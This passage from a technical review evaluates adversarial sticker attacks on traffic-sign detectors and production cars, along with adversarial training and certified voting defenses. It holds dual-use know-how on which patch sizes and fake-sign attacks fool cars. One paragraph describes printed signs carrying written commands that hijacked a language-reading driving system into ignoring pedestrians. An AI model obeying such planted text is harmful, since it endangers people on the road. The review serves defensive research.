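For REAP-S, the researchers also report the attack success rate, which counts only signs that the detector got right without a patch. The small patch succeeded on 39% of signs with Faster R-CNN, 39% with YOLOF and 28% with DINO. The medium patch reached 56%, 53% and 38%, and the large one 82 to 86%. These figures are higher than the paper's conclusion suggests, which is that clearly visible patches work against an undefended detector on fewer than 28% of signs. Only the small patch on DINO roughly fits that claim. The text also gives the rise in errors from the small patch in REAP-S as 8 to 12 points, while the table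 shows 23 to 32.

Small patches did more damage in REAP-S than in REAP, although Hingun and colleagues expected REAP-S to be easier for the defender. This may be because the attacker had ten times as many photographs to compute each patch from. If so, the error rates in REAP are low partly because the attacker had very little data.

Results also differ greatly between signs, which the averages don't show. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) give the results by shape in the preprint they posted earlier and later updated. In the table below, the share of the sign that the small patch covers comes from the assumed sign sizes, and the other columns give success rates in REAP-S.

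| Sign | Share covered | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62% | 80% | 50% |
| Square | 18% | 80% | 66% | 92% |
| Triangle | 18% | 66% | 59% | 11% |
| Circle | 15% | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| Triangle pointing down (yield) | 10% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Octagon (stop) | 9% | 28% | 19% | 2% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10% | 12% | 3% |

The attack usually works better when the patch covers more of the sign. Some of that effect may come from simply hiding part of the sign, as with the plain squares that D'Urso and colleagues put on a stop sign. REAP's results tables have no row for a plain sticker, so the effect of the pattern is unknown. This matters most for the large patch, whose area equals 37% of a stop sign, 72% of a square sign and 92% of a small rectangle. A detector might miss a sign with 92% of its face covered whatever pattern the patch had.

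### Why simpler tests gave higher success rates

Hingun and colleagues compared REAP-S with the kind of synthetic test that was common before it. They took one clean drawing of each sign, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and pasted it with its patch at a random place in a street photograph. In that test, the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 73% of signs, YOLOF on 89% and DINO on 57%, roughly twice the rates in REAP-S.

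The synthetic test overestimates attack success by a different amount for each sign, which makes the error hard to correct. With Faster R-CNN, the success rate fell from 85% in the synthetic test to 10% on photographed signs for large rectangles, and from 51% to 34% for medium ones, reversing their order. It fell from 98% to 28% for stop signs, but only from 100% to 89% for small diamonds. The synthetic results also depended heavily on arbitrary settings. For many signs, changing the range of rotation moved the success rate by 20 to 40%.

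Lighting explains much of the difference. When the researchers drew the patches without relighting them, mAP under attack fell by a further 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 17 for YOLOF. Unadjusted patches are often brighter than anything else on the sign, which gives the attacker contrast that real ink in the shade would not have. Simply moving and scaling the patch, instead of applying the perspective transform, lowered mAP by only 3 points for Faster R-CNN and 1 for YOLOF. Hingun and colleagues also name the patch's position as one of the most important factors. That is plausible, but their published comparisons vary only lighting and geometry, so they don't measure how much position matters.

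### Training detectors on patched signs

The researchers tried adversarial training as a defense. At each training step, they computed a patch against the current detector, put it at a random place on a sign, and trained the detector to give the right answer anyway. Unlike most patch defenses, this requires no assumption about the number or size of patches, but it also provides no proof that the detector will resist them.

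Adversarial training worked very well against small patches. In REAP, the small patch raised the error rate of the trained Faster R-CNN from 3.1% to 3.8%, and that of the trained YOLOF from 21.0% to 22.5%. The defense was much weaker against large patches, which pose the greatest threat. They raised the error rates to 13.9% and 57.7%, respectively, and in REAP-S they succeeded on 54% of signs with the trained Faster R-CNN and 64% with the trained YOLOF.

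The effect on accuracy for clean images is unclear. Hingun and colleagues put the loss at about 5 points of mAP, but in their table for REAP, mAP without a patch rose from 72.9 to 73.3 for Faster R-CNN, from 54.8 to 55.0 for YOLOF and from 68.2 to 74.2 for DINO.

After adversarial training, DINO made errors on 9.4% of signs without a patch but, oddly, on only 1.8% of signs with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the patches. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a detector trained on patched objects learns to use the patch to locate the object. If DINO did this, an attacker might do better with a very different patch.

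Li and colleagues' own experiments on detectors of people are a reason not to generalize from REAP. They measured average precision under an attack computed against the defended detector. An undefended Faster R-CNN scored 37.3, and one trained on square patches alone scored 35.4, so the training did not help. Adding faint changes over the whole image during training raised the score to 72.8. Choosing the most sensitive parts of each patch raised it to 77.6, while average precision on clean images fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. Plain patch training may have been enough for signs because they vary less in appearance than people do, but it may not be enough against other patches on signs.

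### Are patches a smaller threat than believed?

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks "may present a smaller threat than previously believed". Their results support this for a single 10-inch sticker but not for larger ones. The researchers say the patches Eykholt's group had used on detectors were about as large as the pair of 10×20-inch patches, and attacks at that size also have high success rates in REAP. The benchmark results are therefore largely consistent with the earlier physical tests, and they also show that smaller stickers are much less effective.

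They also argue that people would notice such large patches and remove them. But a sticker only has to stay up until the car arrives, and people often ignore graffiti on signs.

A more serious problem is that the main results don't always use the strongest attack. The researchers tried two attacks, Eykholt and colleagues' method and DPatch, each with two optimization algorithms. The main results use only one of these four combinations, chosen because it worked consistently against the adversarially trained detectors. Against undefended YOLOF and DINO, it was the weakest of the four. The best combination reached 48% instead of 39% on YOLOF, and 32% instead of 28% on DINO.

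The transfer results are direct evidence that the searches missed better patches. Patches computed on the adversarially trained YOLOF fooled the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on 7.0% of signs, while patches computed on that Faster R-CNN itself fooled it on 5.1%. An attacker with full access to a detector should do at least as well as one without it.

Surprised by their results, Hingun and colleagues tried computing a separate patch for every photographed sign. With small patches, this raised the success rate from 5% to 16% on the trained Faster R-CNN, from 18% to 28% on YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. They call these rates an upper bound for all weaker attackers, which would be true if the search had found the best patch for each photograph. But it ran for only 100 steps, a tenth as many as the attack with one patch per sign type, so the rates are lower bounds on what an attacker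 who tailors the patch to each photograph could achieve. A real attacker can't print a new sticker for every frame and is weaker in that respect.

These rates also don't measure how often a car would be fooled, because REAP contains single photographs, while a car films each sign many times as it approaches.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, deal with part of this problem by building a three-dimensional model of a real scene from many photographs, attaching a fixed patch to an object in it and rendering the scene from new viewpoints. To make the comparison missing from REAP's realism check, they also printed the patches, photographed them in seven scenes, three of them with road signs, and rendered the same views. The patches fooled a classifier in 45.3% of the photographs, 46.0% of the renders from the three-dimensional model and 51.7% of the images made by pasting in a geometrically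 adjusted patch.

The close match is partly due to errors that cancel out. From less than a meter away and more than 45 degrees off center, the printed patches almost never worked, while pasting predicted 60% success. Nearly straight on from 3 meters or more, the printed patches succeeded in 25% of photographs, while pasting predicted 14% and the three-dimensional model 42%. Yuan and Zhang did not test REAP's renderer, which also adjusts the light. But REAP pastes flat patches too, mostly onto signs much farther away than 3 meters, and these results suggest that it could either overestimate or underestimate how often patches succeed.

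In 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, Yuan and Zhang found that patches meant to hide a sign lost much of their effect as the camera moved away from the view used to compute them. That fits REAP's modest success rates for one patch across many photographs, but they tested only existing attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a newer attack that lowered detectors' mAP more than three older attacks did, though its tests used everyday photographs and patches on simulated trucks. Neither study reruns REAP with a stronger attack, so the low success rate of a 10-inch sticker has still been shown only for two attack methods from 2017 and 2018.

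## Tests on production cars

To test a production car, outside researchers design a sticker with their own model, print it, drive past it and check the car's output. This is slow and expensive, and the published tests cover only a few vehicles.

### One car at a time

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a maker of car electronics, ran the first test of this kind that they knew of and reported it in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They trained classifiers on the speed limit signs in GTSRB and computed gray changes over the whole face of a sign that could pass for wear or sun damage. Among patch attacks, these count as posters, which replace the entire sign.

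They expected fewer than 5% of such signs to work on a car they knew nothing about, and printing hundreds of full-size signs was impractical. So they showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 meters at various angles, and ran a second classifier on the photographs. It misclassified about 100 of the signs from more than 90% of the positions where it classified the original correctly. They chose by hand which of these to print.

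On a test track in the Negev desert, researchers drove one production car past printed adversarial signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its recognition system. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap. Some successes were unplanned, with the recognition system freezing for about a minute. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the car reported no sign, although that would be a success for an attack meant to hide the sign. The 40% is a share of signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so it shows that an attacker can find signs that work but does not measure how often a newly computed sign would.

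*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, reports that a strip of black tape on a speed limit sign made a Tesla misread it. According to CBS News, technicians stuck the tape across the middle of the first digit on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control accelerated. The cars in these tests used a Mobileye camera system that Tesla had stopped using in 2016, and McAfee found that the newest Teslas did not appear to read traffic signs. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a sign projected from a drone made another Mobileye product, the 630 PRO, issue a false notification.

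*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest forerunner of the later tests. The test used a new car that recognized only speed limits and displayed each limit after passing the sign. The car correctly displayed the limit from an unaltered "40" sign, but not from two altered versions, one computed to hide the sign and the other to cause any misreading. The test covered only one car and one type of sign, and Wang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had tried each attack only once.

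### Three attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether any published attack works on production cars in general. They chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: those of Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2019), and Jia and colleagues. No code was available, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph sign.

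The four cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers call them C1 to C4 and list five models, including one they did not test. The five are the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognized only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. With three attacks and two detectors, these five pairs of car and sign make 30 combinations.

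The tests took place on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 meters from the sign and approached at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which means before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign, because these cars display a new limit only once it applies. With unaltered signs, every car displayed the right sign in all three runs.

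| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Twenty-eight combinations failed in every run. The other two succeeded in every run, and both hid the stop sign from C2. One was Eykholt and colleagues' attack computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLOv5. Both attacks failed on C2 when each was computed on the other detector, and neither hid the speed limit sign from it. Transfer between research models is apparently a poor guide to transfer to cars, since the attack with the best published transfer rate never worked and the one with the worst rate did.

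The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% partly reflects a change in measure. The original papers mostly report the share of video frames that a research model got wrong, while Wang and colleagues report the share of complete drives in which a car failed to display the sign.

The 6.67% is also an average over all six designs (three attacks, each computed on two detectors), so it applies to an attacker who picks a design at random and doesn't know which car will come by. An attacker who can rent a car and try all six needs only one that works. To that attacker, one of the five pairs of car and sign was vulnerable, as was one of the two cars that recognize stop signs.

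Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they count all sales of the five listed brands even though they tested only four cars, and they assume that one model can represent everything a brand sells.

### A memory for signs

Wang and colleagues discovered the cars' memory for signs, which they call spatial memorization, while looking for reasons why the attacks failed so often.

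The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they inferred from the display whether a car had stored a sign in memory. With the car parked, they held up a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid it, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where it had been. If the car had not stored a speed limit sign, the display should have stayed blank. On cars C2, C3 and C4, the limit appeared just as the car passed the empty spot. On C2, a stop sign stayed on the display during the wait and disappeared at the same point. The results were the same in all three runs for every waiting time, even when the sign had been visible for only one second.

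Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, keeps an object for at most about three seconds after it is no longer detected. The memory in these cars lasted at least 20 times as long and ended when the car reached a certain place rather than after a fixed time. C1 showed no such memory in any run.

If a car stores the signs it detects, even a brief detection of a real sign is enough for the car to display it when needed, no matter how well a hiding attack works afterwards. The car also stores phantom signs, so an appearing attack needs only one false detection.

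Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. Their own results are a reason for caution, because C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six designs, while C2 had it and missed the stop sign with two of them. Differences between the cars' recognition models must matter as well. (C1 may have had a similar advantage for another reason. The test counted a stop sign as recognized if the car displayed it before passing, which a brief detection might be enough to achieve.)

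### Success over a whole approach

Researchers usually average an attack's success over all frames, or over several ranges of distance. This average can be very misleading when a car has a memory like this. For example, an attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half has an average success of 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern fails every time, because the car stores the sign in the first half, while an appearing attack succeeds every time.

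Wang and colleagues therefore propose two measures of success over the whole approach, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Let d be the distance over which the model can detect an unaltered sign. Divide it into n equal stretches, and let fᵢ be the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack succeeds. The car drives at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign. It covers a distance of vt in that time, so the whole approach gives it d/(vt) chances to store the sign, and each stretch gives it d/(nvt). Then

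SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

The first formula multiplies the probabilities of success at each chance. The second subtracts the probability of failing at every chance from 1.

As a simplified example, suppose an attack has 20 independent chances to succeed as the car approaches. A hiding attack has to work every time, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds over the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack has to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Twenty chances is realistic for the parking garage, where the car took about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 mph and a sign visible for one second was enough to trigger the memory.

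An appearing attack has to succeed only once during a car's approach, while a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment. If both have the same success rate at each moment, the appearing attack therefore does at least as well overall. With five independent chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

Wang and colleagues then applied the new measures to the published hiding attacks. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from 0 to 30 meters and ran research detectors on the footage. The white-box tests used the same type of detector that the original researchers had attacked. The transfer results are averages over six other detectors. The figures for the whole approach are averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

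| Attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the three attacks thus fall to 6.6% or less even with full access to the model. Oddly, the same two do better as transfer attacks, because a low success rate in just one range of distances makes the product low. In the white-box test, Eykholt and colleagues' attack succeeded in nearly every frame beyond 20 meters, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters. Jia and colleagues' attack fell to 3.1% between 15 and 20 meters.

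The correction lowers the measured success of hiding attacks but raises that of appearing attacks. By the usual average, Zhao and colleagues' white-box hiding attack looked three times as effective as their appearing attack (87.1% against 29.1%). Over the whole approach, the appearing attack was about twice as effective as the hiding attack (87.6% against 45.1%), and in the transfer tests it was about five times as effective (64.2% against 12.4%).

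The new measure can also change how much a technical improvement appears to help. Zhao and colleagues had designed a pattern with separate regions for near and far views. Adding it to Eykholt and colleagues' method raised the average success of an appearing attack from 67.6% to 82.8%, but raised its success over the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

These formulas are better than a plain average, but the exact percentages depend on two assumptions that the tests can't confirm. One is that an attack's success at each moment is independent of its success at the others. Frames from the same approach have the same light, the same camera and much the same angle, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. If each attack either worked at every moment of an approach or failed at every moment, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each moment would also have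 a 90% success rate over the whole approach, and an appearing attack with 10% would stay at 10%. Real drives are probably somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

Wang and colleagues know only that the storage time t, the time a car needs to store a sign, is at most one second. A car driving the last 30 meters to a sign at 25 mph has fewer than three chances to store it if t is a full second. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames at every distance then succeeds about 75% of the time. If t is 0.05 seconds, the car has 54 chances and the same attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

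A third weakness, more important for safety, is that SysHA counts a hiding attack as a failure even if the car detects the sign only at the last moment. Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the stop sign in most frames beyond 15 meters. A car at 35 mph covers 15 meters in less than a second, so a warning then would come too late for the driver to stop at the sign. The test on production cars had the same weakness, because it counted a stop sign as recognized whenever the car displayed it before passing it.

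### Slow driving, few runs and rebuilt attacks

At 5 mph, the production cars had far more time to detect each sign than they would at normal speed, which makes hiding a sign harder under Wang and colleagues' formula. The last 50 meters take about 22 seconds at 5 mph but only about three at 35 mph. If a car needs a full second to store a sign, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate in each second would succeed overall about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph. Speed may also weaken an attack, for instance by blurring the pattern, and Yuan and colleagues found that their fluorescent ink worked less well on a moving vehicle. Still, the 6.67% is not a safe estimate for normal speed.

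Three runs per combination also leave a lot of room for chance. A sticker that fools a car half the time would fail three times in a row in one of eight such tests. Wang and colleagues say they could not afford the 30 or more runs per combination that a proper statistical test would need.

The rebuilt attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. In their own road test, Jia and colleagues hid a sign from YOLOv5 in 96.5% of frames at 20 to 30 km/h. The rebuilt version reached 47.5% in Wang and colleagues' white-box test. The figures are not directly comparable because the signs and conditions differed, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not replicate the original set-ups exactly. Some of the 28 failures may therefore be due to flaws in the rebuilt attacks.

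The results also don't show how well the cars would resist an attacker who had extracted the software, or how they would perform in rain or with other types of sign. Only the research group and the companies it informed know which model C2 is, so others can't easily repeat the successful attacks. The software may also have changed since the tests, especially because Wang and colleagues reported the two attacks to C2's manufacturer.

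### Fake signs and newer driving systems

One false detection can be enough for an appearing attack, so production cars should be more vulnerable to appearing attacks than to hiding attacks. Wang, the lead author, told UC Irvine (2025) that the memory makes spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". But Wang and colleagues' measurements on cars focused on hiding attacks, and their figures for appearing attacks come from research detectors. The university's announcement also refers to self-driving vehicles and Waymo's robotaxis, but all five models on the researchers' list are ordinary consumer cars.

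Two related studies tested fake signs on production cars, with high success rates. Both share authors with Wang and colleagues' paper, so they are not fully independent of it. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato and colleagues (2023) showed a Tesla Model 3 printed pictures from an image generator, and the car detected 73% of them as stop signs.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested their generated pictures on two cars from leading brands. Because one car did not recognize stop signs, they used a fake 5 km/h limit. They also tried a fake "children crossing" sign on the other car. They put the pictures directly in front of the car or off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. After each pass they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory, as Wang and colleagues recommend. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the fake signs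 in 97% of passes.

The contrast between 97% and 6.67% is consistent with memory helping appearing attacks and hurting hiding attacks. It doesn't prove that memory is the cause, because Ma and colleagues also used a newer method, different signs and apparently different cars. They also report no control test on the cars, such as one with a similar picture not steered toward fooling a detector. In their digital tests, the attack almost never worked without that steering, so the computed features probably matter on the cars too. But a car that tends to report any round picture as a speed limit would also produce a high success rate.

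A car may display a fake sign without braking for it. Ma and colleagues checked the displays of production cars but tested the effect on driving only in simulation. McAfee's tape test remains the clearest case in this section of a production car changing its speed because of an altered sign.

Other recent work deals with end-to-end driving systems, in which a trained model turns sensor data into driving commands. *AD$^2$* (2026) measures how camera attacks affect such systems in traffic, including the violations they cause. These attacks interfere with the camera's images during the drive, continuously or at intervals, without stickers on signs. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) evaluates attacks on complete driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator.

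Systems that can read language have a different weakness. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes experiments in which Burbano and colleagues put up signs with written commands, and an autonomous driving system then ignored pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. The attack works through the meaning of the words, so a person can read it too, and a defense that looks for strange patterns might miss it. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* notes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

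The successful attacks described here were all researchers' own tests. UC Irvine warns that anyone with a color printer, a graphics card and freely available software could make such stickers, but gives no example of anyone using them maliciously on a public road.

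## Proof by voting: smoothing over small pieces of the image

A certificate covers every sticker within the threat model, not only the ones that researchers printed and tested on cars. Many certified defenses obtain certificates by cutting the image into small pieces, classifying each piece separately and taking a vote.

### Why the first certified defense stayed with small images

The first certified patch defense, by Chiang and colleagues, follows ranges of values through the network, a method called interval bound propagation. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between lower bounds l and upper bounds u. If the layer multiplies them by weights W and adds constants a, its outputs lie within

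W(u + l)/2 + a ± |W|(u − l)/2

where |W| is W without its minus signs. These ranges are often much too wide, because the calculation treats all values as if they varied independently. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the calculated range for it runs from −1 to 1.

Chiang and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduced their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, their largest network classifies about 89% of images correctly after ordinary training. When trained to resist 5×5-pixel patches, it reached a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3%.

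Every patch position needs its own calculation, so training the large network on all of them would have taken almost 15 days. The researchers trained on only a few positions per image and checked the rest afterwards. In a 224×224-pixel image, a common size for ImageNet, a 32×32 patch has 37,249 possible positions, about 48 times as many as a 5×5 patch has in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Counting the votes a patch can change

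Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, gave a proof that does not depend on the network's internals. For each column of an image w pixels wide, their defense keeps a vertical band b pixels wide starting at that column, blanks out the rest, and has a neural network classify what is left. Bands that run past the right edge continue at the left edge, so there are w of them. Each classification counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

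A patch p pixels wide covers columns i to i + p − 1, and a band that starts at column x covers columns x to x + b − 1. The two overlap only if x lies between i − b + 1 and i + p − 1, which leaves Δ = p + b − 1 possible starting columns. Every other band contains the same pixels as before the attack, so the network gives the same answer for it.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the leading class c on the clean image, and n_d the number for another class d. At worst, the attacker takes Δ votes from c and gives them all to d. Then c still has at least n_c − Δ votes, and d has at most n_d + Δ. So c is certain to win if, for every other class d,

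n_c − n_d > 2(p + b − 1)

A lead of exactly 2Δ could end in a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class that comes first in their list, so a lead of 2Δ is enough if c comes before d.

The proof also works for square blocks of b×b pixels. An image h pixels high and w pixels wide has hw such blocks. A p×p patch overlaps blocks that start in any of p + b − 1 rows and p + b − 1 columns, so it can change up to (p + b − 1)² votes. The leading class must therefore be ahead by more than 2(p + b − 1)² votes.

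Take an image with 32 columns, bands 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide. The patch can change 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 votes, so the leading class needs a lead of more than 16 for the image to have a certificate. If "stop" beats "yield" by 25 votes to 7, its lead is 18, and "stop" still wins by 17 to 15 after the worst attack. The image therefore has a certificate. If the vote is 22 to 10, the lead is only 12, and the worst attack would make "yield" win by 18 to 14. That image has no certificate, although a real attack might well fail, because the attacker would need a position where nearly all the affected bands vote for "stop" and a single pattern that changes those votes to "yield".

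The count doesn't depend on which bands the patch touches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer rule from later defenses, which checks each patch position separately. Suppose "stop" beats "yield" by 23 votes to 9, and every patch position touches at most six "stop" votes and at least two "yield" votes. At worst, the patch switches six votes and "stop" still wins 17 to 15, so a lead of 14 is enough.

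With vertical bands, only the patch's width matters, so the certificate in the example also covers a strip 5 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. No certificate of this kind covers a horizontal strip across the whole image, however thin, because it touches every band. Wide patches can also touch too many bands. The lead cannot exceed the number of bands, so in the example even a unanimous vote is not enough against a patch 14 pixels wide.

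On CIFAR-10, voting over bands achieved a certified accuracy of 57.6% against 5×5 patches, nearly double the 30.3% of interval bound propagation, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Training took 2.5 hours instead of 15.4 on the same type of graphics card. The method worked less well on ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 13.9% against 42×42 patches in 299×299 images and a clean accuracy of 44.6%. The bands there were 25 pixels wide, so certification required a lead of more than 132 votes from 299 bands.

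### Exact counts instead of random samples

Derandomized smoothing takes its name from randomized smoothing, a defense against faint changes to the whole image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the standard definition. The defended classifier returns the class that a network is most likely to predict after random noise changes every pixel, and this answer stays the same for all images within a certain distance of the original. Nobody can run the network on every possible noise pattern, so researchers estimate the probabilities from a sample. The resulting statistical guarantee holds with high confidence, but an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate.

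Levine and Feizi's earlier defense, against attacks on scattered pixels, keeps a few random pixels and blanks out the others. Keeping 45 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit allows about 4 × 10^73 selections, so that method has to rely on sampling. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 vertical bands, so the network can classify them all and the vote count is exact. When Levine and Feizi sampled the bands at random instead, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.4%, compared with 57.4% when they counted every band.

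### PatchGuard: small receptive fields and masking

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar bound within a single network. An image network computes a grid of features, each of which depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a standard network, this region measures 483×483 pixels, which is larger than a typical input image, so even a small patch can affect most of the features. PatchGuard can instead use BagNet-17, a modified ResNet-50 with receptive fields of only 17×17 pixels.

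If receptive fields are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With s = 1 and r = b, this is the same count as for bands. In BagNet-17 the fields are 8 pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch can affect a window of 6×6 features in a grid of 26×26, or about 5% of them.

This limit is not enough by itself, because each feature contributes a score for every class instead of a single vote, and an attacker can make a few scores enormous. PatchGuard therefore masks suspicious features. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, removes the window with the highest total and adds up the rest.

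Suppose a wrong class has a total score of t outside the attacked window, and the attacker raises its total inside the window to e. PatchGuard deletes the window where that class has its highest total, which must be at least e, so the class is left with at most t, however large e is. The correct class may lose its scores in both the attacked window and the window that PatchGuard deletes. If its remaining total still exceeds t for every wrong class and every position of the attacked window, the image is certified.

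Against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 26.0% and a clean accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 14.0% and 44.4% for derandomized smoothing. PatchGuard runs the network only once, so it took 17 milliseconds per image instead of 388. On ImageNette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes, it had 86.7% certified and 95.0% clean accuracy.

The defender must choose the window's size in advance, and PatchGuard gives no certificates against patches too large for it. But choosing a larger window than necessary reduces certified accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, a window meant for 3% patches lowered certified accuracy against 1% patches from 89.0% to 87.1%.

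### Faster and more accurate votes with transformers

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) keeps Levine and Feizi's voting rule but uses a vision transformer to classify the bands. A vision transformer divides an image into square tiles and can relate any tile to any other in every layer. It can also skip tiles that are completely blank, which make up most of the image when only one band is visible. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has to process the blank area too.

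The table gives results on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image. The times are for 1,024 images on a data-center graphics card, and PatchGuard's accuracy figures come from its own paper.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing, earlier result | 44.4% | 14.0% | 149.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 3.05 |
| Voting with ResNet-50, retrained | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
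| Voting with a small transformer | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Voting with a larger transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| The same, with bands of 37 pixels instead of 19 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| The same, with 19-pixel bands at every tenth column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

Some of the improvement came from stopping training earlier, which also helped ResNet-50. The small transformer is about the size of ResNet-50, so the 13-percentage-point difference in their certified accuracy is a fair measure of how much the new type of network contributed.

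Starting a band only at every tenth column makes voting about ten times faster and barely affects the proof. A 32-pixel patch can then change 5 of 23 votes instead of 50 of 224. A 23-pixel patch, which covers 1% of the image, can also change 5, so certified accuracy is 36.9% against both sizes.

Voting lowers the larger transformer's clean accuracy by almost 9 percentage points, from 81.8% to 73.2%. Salman and colleagues describe their clean accuracy as comparable to that of an undefended network. Their best figure, the same 73.2%, is close to the 76.1% of an undefended ResNet-50.

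Accuracy has improved little since then. For patches of the same size, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists a voting defense from 2022 with 41.4% certified and 70.8% clean accuracy, and one from 2024 with 41.2% and 71.4%.

### Recent work on what a vote can guarantee

CostCert, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, guarantees only that the correct class stays among the k classes with the most votes. Older rules compare the correct class with each rival separately, as if the attacker could give all Δ votes to every rival at once. CostCert instead calculates how many votes the attacker would need in total to push the correct class out of the top k. Its certified accuracy was still up to 57.3% against 96-pixel patches, while PatchGuard's had dropped to zero. A guarantee for k above 1 is of little use for traffic signs, because a car needs a single speed limit. For k = 1, CostCert's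 condition is the same as the finer rule's.

Certificates for images that may already contain a patch are more relevant to cars than ordinary certificates, which start from a clean test image with a known label. The voting proof can provide both. If the leading class in a camera image is ahead by more than 2Δ votes, every image that differs from it by one patch gets the same class, including the clean image from before any attack. The system can therefore establish that no patch within the threat model changed its answer, without knowing the correct label. The answer may still be wrong, because the classifier could have misread the clean sign too.

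An attack can reduce the lead by 2Δ, so a clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ to be sure of passing this check after an attack. In the example with 32 columns, that would be a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on ImageNet, the voting defense from 2024 guaranteed a correct answer that still passes the check for 30.5% of images with 16-pixel patches and 12.1% with 32-pixel patches.

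*Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that voting guarantees depend on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold in practice. Placement is not a problem for a single patch, because the proof covers every position. The objection is stronger when a patch is larger than assumed or when there is more than one. Two stickers far apart can change 2Δ votes, so the leading class would again need a lead of more than 4Δ.

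### Signs that differ by one digit

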